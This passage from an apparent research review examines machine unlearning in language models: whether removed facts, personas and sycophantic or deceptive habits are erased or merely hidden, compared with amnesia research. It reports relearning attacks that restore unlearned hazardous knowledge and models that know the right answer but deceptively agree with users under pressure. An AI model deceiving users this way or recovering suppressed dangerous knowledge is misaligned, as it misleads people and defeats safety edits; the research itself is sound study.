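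Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, compared these methods on Pythia-70M, a very small language model that can recite several software licences. They measured how far each method lowered the log-probability of the memorised texts, and used perplexity to measure how well the model still predicted other text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so a lower value means better prediction.

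| Method | Fall in log-probability per token, memorised texts | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.2 | 10,199 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 491 |
| Refusal tuning | 1.1 | 241 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 285 |

Gradient ascent removed the licences by ruining the model, and RMU hardly affected them. RMU does better at the task it was designed for, suppressing a whole subject in a larger model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. RMU cut accuracy on these questions by 48 per cent of its original value, but it also cut accuracy on related but harmless subjects, such as college biology, by 28 per cent.

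### Recovered or learned again

In a relearning attack, a tester briefly trains the unlearned model and checks whether the knowledge comes back. Hermann Ebbinghaus applied the same principle to his own memory in the 1880s. He measured forgetting by how much less time he needed to relearn a list of syllables than he had needed to learn it. If relearning is much faster, some of the first learning must have remained.

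However, the extra training may simply teach the fact again. Rupa and Andy trained a transformer with about 800,000 weights to recall a secret sentence, then edited its attention weights until the secret had almost no chance of appearing. A single training step on the secret brought its probability back above 0.9. This doesn't prove that the secret survived the edit, because the training step contained it. The unedited network, which could already recall the secret, took two steps by the same measure, so the number of steps can't be a good guide to what a network holds. It would help to know how many steps a network that had never learned the secret would need, but Rupa and Andy do not report this. When they trained the edited network for 50 steps on ordinary text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.003.

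*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets out a fairer test, which leaves the target facts out of the extra training and compares the unlearned model with one retrained without them. If only the unlearned model recovers the facts, it must have retained something the other model lacked.

Even when the extra training leaves out the forgotten facts, the test still needs the comparison with a retrained model. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies the test to knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent people, places and their relations as lists of numbers and predict missing links between them. The retrained model had never seen the missing facts, but it recovered some of them after the extra training, presumably because the remaining links made them easy to guess.

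Language models can also work out a missing fact from others. A model that has forgotten that Ben is Ann's brother can still infer it if it knows that both are Carl's children. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that removing one family relationship could require removing more than ten other facts. None of the four methods it tested could remove at least 80 per cent of the necessary facts while keeping at least 80 per cent of the rest.

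Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced a control that has become a standard reference. They divided the unlearned facts into two groups, retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. Like Peng and colleagues' reset test, this works only if learning some items gives no help with the rest, as with the years of unrelated events. Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same retraining and defined

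recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the second group) / (original model's accuracy on the second group)

with both accuracies measured after retraining. For facts that the models had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88 per cent with every method they tried. They concluded that the methods had mostly hidden the information. Stronger unlearning, which did serious damage to the model's other knowledge, didn't prevent the recovery.

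The recovery rate somewhat overstates what survived, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Suppose that after retraining, the original model gets 60 per cent of four-option questions right and the unlearned model gets 53 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent. A model with no knowledge left would still get 25 per cent right by guessing, a recovery rate of 42 per cent. After subtracting those 25 points from both scores, the unlearned model has regained 28 of the original model's 35 points, or 80 per cent.

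Relearning also reversed RMU in the more recent experiment on Llama. Ataee and Triantafillou found that after a fixed amount of further training, the model had regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions. This was nearly all it had lost, judging by the results for four other methods. Those methods reduced accuracy by 55 to 59 per cent of its original value, to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing. The original accuracy must therefore have been roughly 55 to 61 per cent, and RMU must have lowered it by 27 to 29 points.

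Three of the 12 methods serve as a control because they had left the model practically unchanged. The same further training raised those three models' scores by at most 0.6 of a point. If the training had been teaching new answers, these models should have improved too, since they were still getting about four in ten questions wrong.

Models trained with gradient ascent regained almost nothing. This isn't good evidence of erasure, because the method had damaged them so badly that any remaining knowledge could hardly have been detected.

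*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) gives one reason why recovery can be so easy. It studies small networks whose learned rules researchers can read from the weights. After the researchers erased one rule, training on unrelated rules could bring it back, and the weights retraced almost exactly the line along which the erasure had moved them. At least in these networks, unlearning had added a shift on top of the old knowledge, and ordinary training tended to reverse it.

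### Old facts that return by themselves

Unintended forgetting can also be temporary. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on invented biographies that gave facts such as each person's home town and employer. They randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

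The model's recall of facts about group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. As it learned the new facts, it regained part of its knowledge of group A without seeing those biographies again. Its recall of group A then declined slowly, and this time the loss lasted.

The collapse happens because questions about different people's home towns look much alike to the model. Training on the new people therefore changes its internal activity in a similar way for everybody. The quickest way to improve on the new facts is to favour all the answers in B's half, and this hurts group A. Suppose the model gives four towns the following scores for someone from group A and answers with the highest:

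| | Lisbon (correct) | Porto | Boston | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on new people | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After 6 is added to B's half | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

The model now answers "Boston", but Lisbon still scores higher than Porto. Subtracting 6 from the scores in B's half restores the right answer, and a person can do this without knowing it.

The recovery comes from normalisation, a step in which a transformer rescales its internal numbers to a fixed overall size. If the shared shift has size *s* and the part specific to one person has size σ, rescaling leaves the specific part with a relative size of

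σ / √(*s*² + σ²)

With σ at 1, raising *s* from 0 to 3 shrinks this from 1 to 0.32. Early on, the specific parts for the new people point to wrong answers, so shrinking them improves the model's predictions. Once they point to the right answers, shrinking them makes predictions worse, so training removes the shift and many of the old facts become available again. The old facts never came back in a simplified network without normalisation.

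Palit and colleagues checked this explanation by subtracting the average change from the transformer's scores, and the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. Most of the shift came from the attention layers' value and output weights, which fits the loss of access after VO training in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

Palit and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Its old facts became unavailable in the same way. These facts returned when the new facts gave invented people random employers and cities, but not when the new facts linked real products to their makers. A product's type is a clue to its maker, so the shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. In both cases, they could restore most of the lost facts by removing the single strongest direction from the change to each table of weights. Removing a random direction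 of the same size made no difference.

This is better evidence that the old facts were still stored than a relearning attack provides, because neither the further training nor the edit contained them. It is also a clear example of separable directions, because a change along one direction in shared weights hid many facts at once but left most of the differences between them intact.

In the slow decline, each old fact also drifts separately towards the answers of the new facts that most resemble it. These drifts accumulate, and undoing the shared shift doesn't repair them. Shared weights can therefore lose a fact in either sense, and a single test of recall doesn't show which has happened.

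### Signs of a fact that the model cannot use

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts, one after another, to a language model with four billion weights. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The final model correctly answered only 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts when each fact had been taught by repeating a single statement, but 46 per cent when each had been taught with 24 varied examples.

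They then checked the log-probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. In 54 cases, the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but now failed every question about it. In these cases, it had kept a median of 69 per cent of the log-probability gained from learning the fact. For example, it would have kept that share if learning had raised the log-probability from −60 to −10 and later lessons had lowered it to −25.5. About two thirds of its wrong answers contained material from facts it had learned later.

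In a separate experiment, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference to whether the model could still use it. Teaching the later facts with varied examples instead of repeated statements raised retention of the first fact by about 38 percentage points. This is consistent with the later lessons blocking access to the first fact. But the repeated statements also changed the weights more, so they may simply have done more damage.

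O'Neill and colleagues describe their evidence for lost access as indirect. A statement can remain more probable than it was before the lessons without the model retaining enough information to answer any question about it. Some of the increase may also not be specific to that fact, since 20 lessons in the same two formats could make any sentence of that kind more probable.

Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity while it reads a question. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) adapted the concealed information test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger bodily reaction to the true one. Dingeto recorded a model's activity at each option of multiple-choice questions it could answer, and computed the average difference in activity between right and wrong options. Dingeto then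 used this difference to pick out the option the model appeared to recognise on new questions.

The method worked well on models that stored an answer but did not give it. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that answered correctly only when given a password, it found the right option 93 per cent of the time. But after unlearning with RMU, its success rate fell from 85 per cent to 39 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for questions that the model had never been able to answer. Models in which other researchers had carried out unlearning showed similar falls, though in one of them, Zephyr 7B, the method still found the right option about half the time.

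This is the best evidence here that unlearning does more than stop a model from saying what it knows. But RMU works by scrambling the activity that the test measures, so the test would probably find little even if the weights still held the facts. Llama's recovery after RMU suggests that the weights often do still hold them. Dingeto does not dispute that further training can restore the knowledge, but counts it as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can elicit it. By that definition, a fact can be erased even if the weights make it easy to recover with further training.

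Rupa and Andy's internal test gave the opposite result. They trained a simple classifier to tell the openings of memorised texts from similar openings the model had not memorised. In their small transformer, the classifier still worked perfectly after every published unlearning method they tried. When they also trained the network to imitate one that had never memorised the secrets, it stopped producing them, but the classifier still recognised the openings with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 66 per cent in the network it imitated.

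However, the classifier detects only a general sign that a text is familiar. When Rupa and Andy removed that sign from one layer of Pythia-70M, the model recited the licences almost as well as before. After unlearning, a network may therefore recognise the opening of a text without still storing the rest.

### The fading trace of a single document

Unlearning targets chosen facts, but ordinary training also weakens the effect of what a model read earlier. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this for individual documents. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training before the stage that turns it into a chatbot, and inserted new documents. These came from 7,814 pairs matched for subject, length and difficulty, with one document from each pair chosen at random. They could then compare the resulting model with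 one the Allen Institute for AI had already released, which was trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

After the model was trained once on a new document, the probability it gave to that document's tokens rose about 2 per cent more than the probability it gave to those of a paired document left out of training. The inserted document gained more in 85 per cent of pairs. But documents varied so much that a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the left-out documents caught only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones.

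The trace then faded to 68 per cent of its peak strength after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39 per cent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 per cent after 12,000 to 16,000. These figures are upper limits, because the first measurement usually came a few hundred updates after the reading. What remained at the end of this stage was more durable, and 89 per cent of the average effect survived the later training that turns the model into a chatbot.

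Comparing the two documents in a pair mostly cancels any shift that affects similar documents equally. The fading therefore resembles the slow decline in Palit and colleagues' experiment more than the temporary collapse. The fading may still include some loss of access, because the researchers measured only the model's output.

The pairs were essential because scientific papers that the model had not been trained on also became more probable. This gain came from training on similar papers, and it was nearly twice the effect of training on the paper itself. Something similar could account for part of the 69 per cent that O'Neill and colleagues found.

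Repetition strengthened the trace almost in proportion, so 32 copies of a paper had about 31 times the effect of one. What many conversations share could therefore build up while the trace of each one faded, as in McClelland and Rumelhart's network. A model that cannot identify the conversations behind its caution has probably lost most of what little record it had of them.

One theoretical argument suggests that nothing is lost at all. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, cite a proof about linear layers, the simplest building blocks of neural networks. After ordinary training, the weights of such a layer equal

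W = W₀ + Σ *x*ₙᵀ*e*ₙ

where W₀ is the starting value, *x*ₙ is the *n*th training input and *e*ₙ is the correction that the layer received for it. Every input contributes a term, and Gershman and colleagues take this to mean that the layer never forgets, though access may fail. But the layer stores only the total. If one example adds 2 to a weight and a later one subtracts 2, the weight is the same as if neither had occurred, and nobody can recover the two examples from it. The formula shows that every example had an effect, which is compatible with later examples cancelling it.

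### Lost and recovered memories in brains

Gershman and colleagues make a similar claim about brains. They see no decisive evidence that stored memories are ever permanently lost, and they think retrieval is the main limit on remembering. They compare memory to a book with an index. In their theory, the hippocampus holds the index entries, or keys, and the cortex holds the contents, so damage to the hippocampus would remove the index but leave the contents.

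This theory fits the return of old memories as retrograde amnesia shrinks, and it also fits experiments on animals. If an animal learns a fear and then receives a drug that blocks protein production, it usually shows no fear when tested later, but the fear sometimes reappears after a longer delay. An animal that has lost a fear through repeated harmless exposure can regain it after a single reminder of the shock that caused it.

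Some of this evidence has the same weakness as a relearning attack. A reminder shock might teach the animal to be afraid again, and relatives may tell a patient what happened. The corresponding control for the animal experiment is a second animal that gets the reminder shock but never had the original training.

In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and their colleagues found a way round this problem. They put a light-sensitive protein into the hippocampal cells that were active while mice learned to fear a box, then gave the mice a drug that blocks protein production. The next day, the mice showed little fear in the box. When the researchers used light to activate these cells in a different box, the mice froze. The light gave them no information about the first box or the shock, so a link between those cells and the fear must have survived. Palit and colleagues' edit is good evidence for the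 same reason. The mice's freezing is less informative about what they remembered, because an animal can be afraid without recalling where it learned the fear.

Gershman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Berens and colleagues, in which people learned where words belonged on a display. Over time, they remembered fewer of the locations, but the ones they remembered were as precise as before. Gershman and colleagues infer that memories become inaccessible without decaying. But the result would be the same if some memories had vanished completely and the rest were untouched.

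Brains, like neural networks, probably lose some memories and only lose access to others. In semantic dementia, tissue at the front of the temporal lobes degenerates, causing a severe loss of general knowledge. According to the theory of keys and contents, this destroys the contents themselves. The claim that no memory is ever lost is still hard to refute, because failing to find a memory never proves that it is gone.

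### A disposition beside a hidden fact

Suppose a model has learned that two drugs are dangerous together and warns anyone who mentions both. After unlearning, it still gives the warning but has lost the ability to name the danger when asked. Even if the fact remains in the weights, this refutes premise 2a, which says that no change to shared weights can remove one ability and leave another.

A defender of the objection could make the narrower claim that the disposition survives only because the fact does. The warning might still depend on stored knowledge that the model cannot put into words, similar to Claparède's disconnected trace or Korsakoff's faint one. But if the fact is really gone, the warning must depend on something else in the weights, and the narrower claim is false too.

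If a model keeps a disposition after losing a set of facts, an experimenter has to test whether the facts can return before concluding that the disposition doesn't depend on them. If retraining also brings back facts that weren't in the retraining data, those facts were apparently still stored in the weights. The disposition evidently didn't require the model to be able to recall them, but it may still have depended on them.

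The same is true of patients. If someone's retrograde amnesia later shrinks, a fear they had during the amnesia may have drawn on the missing memories all along. Bechara's patient with hippocampal damage apparently had no lasting memory of the slides and the horn that the sweating could have drawn on. Most of the unlearned language models that researchers have tested are more like the patient whose memories come back.

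## Removing content while a persona stays, and the reverse

Most unlearning experiments remove facts and do not measure the effect on a model's dispositions. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a persona, a set of dispositions that a model expresses consistently across many prompts. They also checked whether a model could forget particular replies while keeping the persona behind them.

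### Rude and polite answers to the same questions

The personas were sycophantic, hallucinating (confidently inventing details), impolite, apathetic and evil. Each had a desirable counterpart, such as a respectful and courteous persona for the impolite one. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, set the persona. One impolite prompt instructed the model to mock the user's reasoning but still provide the information.

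Each model answered 150 questions under five pairs of these instructions, giving 750 pairs of answers. A second language model rejected any pair in which either answer made no sense or did not fit its persona, and the researchers kept 400 of the rest. For the impolite persona, the 400 rude answers became the forget set, and the 400 polite answers to the same questions became the retain set. Because the questions match, the two sets differ mainly in manner rather than subject.

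For the tests, the researchers combined 50 new questions with five newly worded pairs of instructions. This produced 250 prompts that asked for rudeness and 250 that asked for courtesy. A judge model rated how strongly each reply expressed a persona, from 0 to 4. If *L* is the average rating for rudeness under the rude prompts, then

target forgetting = 25 × (4 − *L*)

A model that is thoroughly rude in every reply scores 0, and one that is never rude scores 100. Counterpart preservation is the average courtesy rating under the polite prompts, multiplied by 25. Response quality covers coherence, relevance and completeness, regardless of manner. General utility is the average score on four standard tests of general knowledge (MMLU), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), school science (ARC-Challenge) and following instructions (IFEval).

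Chatbots are normally polite, so these edits remove a readiness to be rude when asked. That readiness is more conditional than a habit of caution that appears unprompted.

### Fewer of the old words, but the same rudeness

In a preliminary test on Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues applied five existing unlearning methods for 30 training steps each. They used exact memorisation and extraction strength to measure how well the model could still reproduce the rude replies the original model had given to the test prompts. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees all the earlier ones. Extraction strength is the share of a reply taken up by the unbroken run of correct tokens at its end.

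NPO, which makes unwanted answers less likely, cut extraction strength from 0.219 to 0.042 and exact memorisation from 0.979 to 0.800, but target forgetting rose only from 5.3 to 8.5. The model could reproduce less of the old replies, but its new ones were about as rude as before.

The fall in extraction strength makes the change in the model's predictions look larger than it is. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens and the model's only mistake is at token 78. Exact memorisation is then 0.99 and extraction strength is 0.22. A second mistake at token 96 lowers exact memorisation to 0.98 but extraction strength to 0.04. The edited model still predicted four fifths of the old wording, as measured by exact memorisation, the steadier of the two.

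The old replies are also an odd kind of content to forget. A man who can't repeat yesterday's insults word for word hasn't lost any knowledge that made him rude. The test does show that suppressing examples of a manner can leave the manner in place, which is useful to anyone trying to remove it. It is much weaker evidence that a disposition can survive the loss of facts.

NPO eventually weakened the persona. In the main comparison, with 75 training steps, target forgetting reached 49 and general utility did not fall. The researchers did not report memorisation there, so the rudeness may have taken longer to fade than the wording. Their version of NPO also trained the model on the polite replies, which probably accounts for part of the change. The same method almost eliminated Llama's sycophantic persona, with a score of 99.5, but scored only 8.8 on its hallucinating persona.

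Two other methods, gradient ascent and RMU, had much higher target forgetting scores in the preliminary test (73.7 and 75.0), but their response quality was about 1 out of 100. The judge gave no persona rating to replies without interpretable content, so the scores were based on 19 of the 250 replies for gradient ascent and three for RMU. In the main comparison, where both methods left the model coherent, they scored 3.8 and 16.2.

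### Pushing the model off a persona direction

Li and colleagues designed their own method, PACE, to remove the manner itself. It starts from a persona direction, which they compute at a given layer. They average the model's activations over the tokens of a rude reply, do the same for the polite reply to the same question, and subtract the second average from the first. Averaging these differences over all 400 pairs mostly cancels the subject matter and leaves a direction that tracks rudeness.

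To choose a layer, they look for places where rude and polite prompts differ strongly along this direction. They then subtract the direction from the activations while the model answers, to see whether its behaviour changes. In Llama they choose layer 20, where the subtraction lowers rudeness from 87.5 to 55 out of 100.

The edit itself changes the weights. It acts on the model's state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Let *s* be the amount of the persona direction in that state when the prompt asks for rudeness, and *s₀* the amount in the original model when the prompt asks for courtesy. Let *r* and *r₀* be what remains of the two states once the persona direction is taken out. Training then minimises

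max(0, *s* − *s₀* + *m*) + λ(1 − cos(*r*, *r₀*))

The first term pushes the state off the persona direction by a margin *m*, and falls to zero once the state has moved far enough. The second term keeps the rest of the state close to the state that leads to a courteous answer. For Llama's impolite persona, the researchers set *m* to 0 and λ to 3.

Suppose a state has only three numbers and the first measures rudeness. The rude prompt produces (6, 3, 4) and the polite prompt produces (1, 4, 3). The first term is 6 − 1 = 5. The remaining numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3), have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the second term is 3 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.12. Training lowers the rude prompt's first number to 1 or less and turns its other two towards (4, 3).

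The main comparison gave these results for the impolite persona:

| | Original Llama | NPO | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target forgetting | 3.70 | 49.00 | 100.00 |
| Counterpart preservation | 74.60 | 74.30 | 73.60 |
| Response quality | 74.10 | 85.85 | 93.20 |
| General utility | 68.65 | 68.74 | 63.75 |

The rudeness did not come back when another language model made five attempts per question to provoke it, or when the researchers translated the prompts into four other languages. The sycophantic persona was suppressed less thoroughly, and its score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 under the same kind of attack.

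A single direction does not seem to contain a whole persona. On the sycophantic persona of another model, Gemma-4-12B, the first term alone raised target forgetting to 18.3, the second alone to 14.9, and both together to 59.2. Li and colleagues use the direction for editing and do not claim that it captures the whole persona.

The loss of nearly five points in general utility was uneven. Instruction following fell by 10.5 points, general knowledge by 5.9, school science by 2.6 and arithmetic by 0.5. The drop in instruction following is worrying because a model that had learned to ignore instructions about manner would be polite under both kinds of prompt, and so would score well on both forgetting and preservation. In Gemma-4-12B, the edit removed the impolite persona just as completely while instruction following fell by only 0.6 points, so a general disregard for instructions can't be the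 whole explanation. However, general knowledge in that model fell by 13.9 points.

One sample reply suggests that the edit can also make answers less useful. A user asked whether to spend an entire emergency fund on a medical bill or negotiate with the hospital. The original model sighed repeatedly but advised against the withdrawal. The edited Llama said it could not give personalised advice, offered some general guidance and asked whether that would help. The judge found no rudeness in this reply, but it barely answered the question. The high average score for response quality suggests that most replies were better.

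A model can forget a persona with little loss of general utility. In Qwen3.5-9B, PACE raised forgetting of the sycophantic persona from 0.5 to 79.6, while general utility stayed within 0.2 points of its original value. However, each result comes from a single training run, and language models did all the judging.

### Knowing the answer without giving in

Li and colleagues write that a model may still be able to describe a persona after losing it, but none of their four scores measures this. Even the adversarial test didn't check it, because the attacking model was instructed not to ask for a description of a character. An experimenter could easily test this by asking the edited model to define condescension or to pick the ruder of two letters.

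Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, measured both knowledge and the disposition on the same questions. They studied two language models with 32 billion weights that can answer a question correctly but abandon the answer under pressure. When asked plainly, QwQ-32B answers that Concorde was assembled in Filton. If the system prompt makes pleasing the user the goal and the user suggests a wrong answer, the model states the correct answer in its written reasoning and then agrees with the user.

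They trained each model to reason briefly, acknowledging the pressure and declining to be swayed by it, and then give its own honest answer. They also mixed in harmless tasks with system prompts so that the models would keep obeying such prompts.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers before training | 50.4% | 66.6% |
| Deceptive answers after training | 2.5% | 1.0% |
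| Correct under pressure before training | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Correct under pressure after training | 49.2% | 73.1% |
| Correct without pressure after training | 49.2% | 73.4% |

After training, each model did about as well under pressure as without it, and its score on general knowledge changed by less than a point. This resembles Bechara's patient with amygdala damage, who knew which slides came with the horn but did not react to them. The result is also better evidence than PACE provides, because the facts the models kept are the ones they used to give in on. Brief retraining on deceptive examples brought most of the deception back, so the models had probably kept the disposition but lost access to it.

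Tang and Khanna also tried a simpler method that used honest answers written with no pressure in the prompt. It removed the deception just as well but made the models ignore much else in their system prompts. They kept only 2 of 30 secrets they were prompted to keep, compared with 27 and 28 for the original models. Li and colleagues did not test for this side effect. PACE might cause it too, because it pulls the state under a rude prompt towards the state under a polite one.

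NPO produced a different pattern in QwQ. Tang and Khanna examined 25 replies that an automatic check had flagged as still deceptive after training. In 20 of them, the model had dropped the false claim but kept the flattery, telling users, for instance, that their intuition was "*so close*" to the truth. The lost content was a claim about the world, which makes it a better example than the wording of old insults. However, the model had stopped repeating a falsehood it never believed, so it had not forgotten a fact.

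### How far persona and content overlap

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's activity has to do with persona. They had three models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70 per cent of the differences among the characters.

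In ordinary chat replies, the directions that distinguish characters accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. If so, a persona could change while the subject stays the same, though the persona directions may also carry some content.

A more direct test changed the activations themselves. The strongest direction separates the usual helpful assistant from more theatrical characters. Whenever a model's activations fell below a typical level on this direction, the researchers raised them to that level:

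*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the direction and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the activation measures 2 along *v*, the formula adds 3. If the activation measures 7, it adds nothing. Applying the formula cut harmful replies to prompts that imposed a dangerous persona by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering the models' scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Doing the same with a weight edit such as PACE is harder, because the changed weights affect every prompt.

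Lu and colleagues found nearly the same directions in a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained. This complicates Karpathy's rule that pretraining is for knowledge and fine-tuning for habits, since fine-tuning may mostly select from characters already learned in pretraining. However, the pretrained model's input included replies generated by the fine-tuned one, so some of the similarity may come from that text.

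Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for personas in the weights of Llama-2-13B. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, they scored each weight by its size multiplied by the usual strength of its input when the model processed text in a given persona. They kept the highest-scoring weights and switched off the rest. The sets they kept for introverts and extraverts differed by only 1.34 per cent on average, and those for two other pairs of opposite personas by about 0.75 per cent.

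The two sets of weights differed slightly more in the MLP layers (1.44 per cent) than in attention (1.28 per cent). The opposite would be expected if manner depended mostly on attention and facts mostly on MLP layers. The heavy overlap between the sets is less informative, because a weight's size is the same whatever the model reads, so the method would probably keep much the same weights for any two texts. Still, Ye and colleagues offer no evidence that opposite personas occupy separate parts of the model.

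### Toxic language and dangerous knowledge

Toxic language is close to the impolite persona, and developers often want to remove both it and dangerous knowledge. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested whether one method could do both. Their objective for removing dangerous knowledge, adapted from RMU, reduced toxic output by only 2–3 per cent in models with seven or eight billion weights.

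They then wrote an objective specifically for toxicity. At each of several layers, they trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text, which gave them a toxicity direction *dᵢ* for layer *i*. Training the model then reduced

Σ (*hᵢ* · *dᵢ*)²

where *hᵢ* is the model's activation at layer *i* on toxic text. The sum is zero when no layer's activation has any component along its toxicity direction. With nine layers included, toxic output fell by 6–24 per cent, at a limited cost in general knowledge.

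The layers needed separate directions because the model represents toxicity differently at different depths. In Llama, most pairs of toxicity directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. Editing only one or two layers had little effect.

The figures of 2–3 and 6–24 per cent both come from attempts to remove toxicity. They show that a method designed for knowledge works badly on a manner of speaking, but not that toxicity survives when knowledge is removed, so they don't establish a dissociation between the two. Atil and colleagues do not report the opposite test, using the toxicity objective against dangerous knowledge. Their knowledge method was also erratic at removing knowledge. In Llama it scored zero on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, which happens when general knowledge falls to the level of guessing.

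The better evidence is that the toxicity edit left most general knowledge intact. But the edit may have blocked access to what produces toxic text without removing it. Atil and colleagues describe earlier work which found that preference training left the parts of a model that promote toxic text in place and trained the model to bypass them.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Developers routinely add dispositions to models, and the effect on stored facts also shows how closely dispositions and facts are connected. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with the chatbots developers made from them by further training.

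The researchers located facts with a variant of causal tracing that copies activations instead of adding noise. They copied the activations at one layer and token from a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", into a false one, such as "Seattle is in France", and checked whether the model now leaned towards calling the false statement true. In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of where this worked before and after further training had correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Activations from the pretrained model almost always worked in the chatbot, but copying in the other direction often failed, so the training had apparently added new ways to represent facts while keeping the old ones.

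The direction for telling true statements from false ones was much the same in the pretrained model and the chatbot, but refusal changed much more. The researchers found a refusal direction in each model by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. The chatbot refused 98 per cent of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1 per cent, but removing the pretrained model's direction reduced it only to 95 per cent.

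Those correlations are somewhat weaker evidence that the facts stayed stable than they appear, because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero, and two maps that consist largely of matching zeros will correlate well. Hase and colleagues also found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where edits work. Even so, the contrast with refusal is large, and it fits separable directions better than the view that facts and dispositions depend on nearly the same combinations of weights. Du and colleagues observed a model gaining a disposition, so their result does not show whether the refusals would survive the loss of facts.

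### Why the two edits are not a double dissociation

The NPO and PACE results don't establish a double dissociation, which requires measuring the same two abilities after both edits. NPO appeared to remove content and leave the persona, and PACE appeared to do the reverse, but "content" meant the wording of the model's earlier rude replies after NPO and performance on general tests after PACE.

Measuring memorisation after PACE would not fix this. The old replies were rude, so a model that could no longer be rude would give their insults a low probability, and its memorisation score would fall along with the persona. This would show only a single dissociation, because NPO would have harmed the memorised wording more than the persona, while PACE would have harmed both.

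The evidence that a model can lose a disposition and keep its knowledge is much stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Tang and Khanna's models stopped giving in to pressure but still knew the answers, which refutes premise 2a, the claim that no change to shared weights can remove one ability and leave another. The comparison with amnesia needs the opposite case, in which a model loses facts but keeps its disposition. The evidence for that case consists of partly suppressed wording and a few flattering replies without their false claims. Merullo and colleagues removed many facts from a model, but they did not measure its manner before and after.

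These researchers also didn't test whether a model knew where its persona came from. NPO and PACE did not target that knowledge, and the models may never have had it. Their answers would also be hard to interpret. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it correctly named its developer, a laboratory at Alibaba. When they also steered its activations away from the assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Steering doesn't change the weights, so it had not erased the model's knowledge of its developer. A persona edit could likewise change a model's answers about its origins without removing its knowledge of them.

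## Documents that change behaviour and the dependence of dispositions on facts

A disposition may need particular facts even if facts and dispositions depend on quite different combinations of weights. For example, a model can't reliably warn people about dangerous drugs without information about which drugs are dangerous. Facts a model has read can also give it dispositions that nobody trained directly. If those dispositions keep relying on the facts, removing the facts will remove the dispositions too.

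### An invented character with two habits

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated traits. Acaciawl loved owls and acacia trees. Quanquer was fascinated by quantum physics and wanted to conquer humanity. Ducky explained science in the manner of a rubber duck and urged people to give up their human friends.

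For each character, another language model wrote 1,000 documents in the style of encyclopaedia entries, news articles, novels and so on. The researchers mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained all the model's weights to predict the next token. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's two habits. For Acaciawl, for instance, they trained the model to name the owl as its favourite animal, then asked it about its favourite tree.

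Hahm and colleagues ran this test on two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, and a judge model rated 100 responses for each behaviour.

| Training | Responses showing the second habit |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% |
| Questions and answers only | 0% |
| Documents, then questions and answers on the first habit | 23–93% |
| Documents, then questions and answers on a similar habit, such as a love of eagles | 0–10% |

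The last row covers only Qwen, for which the comparable range after training on the first habit was 49–93 per cent. The second habit therefore required both the documents and training on the first habit, which the documents had linked to it. Hahm and colleagues call such a link a behavioural coupling.

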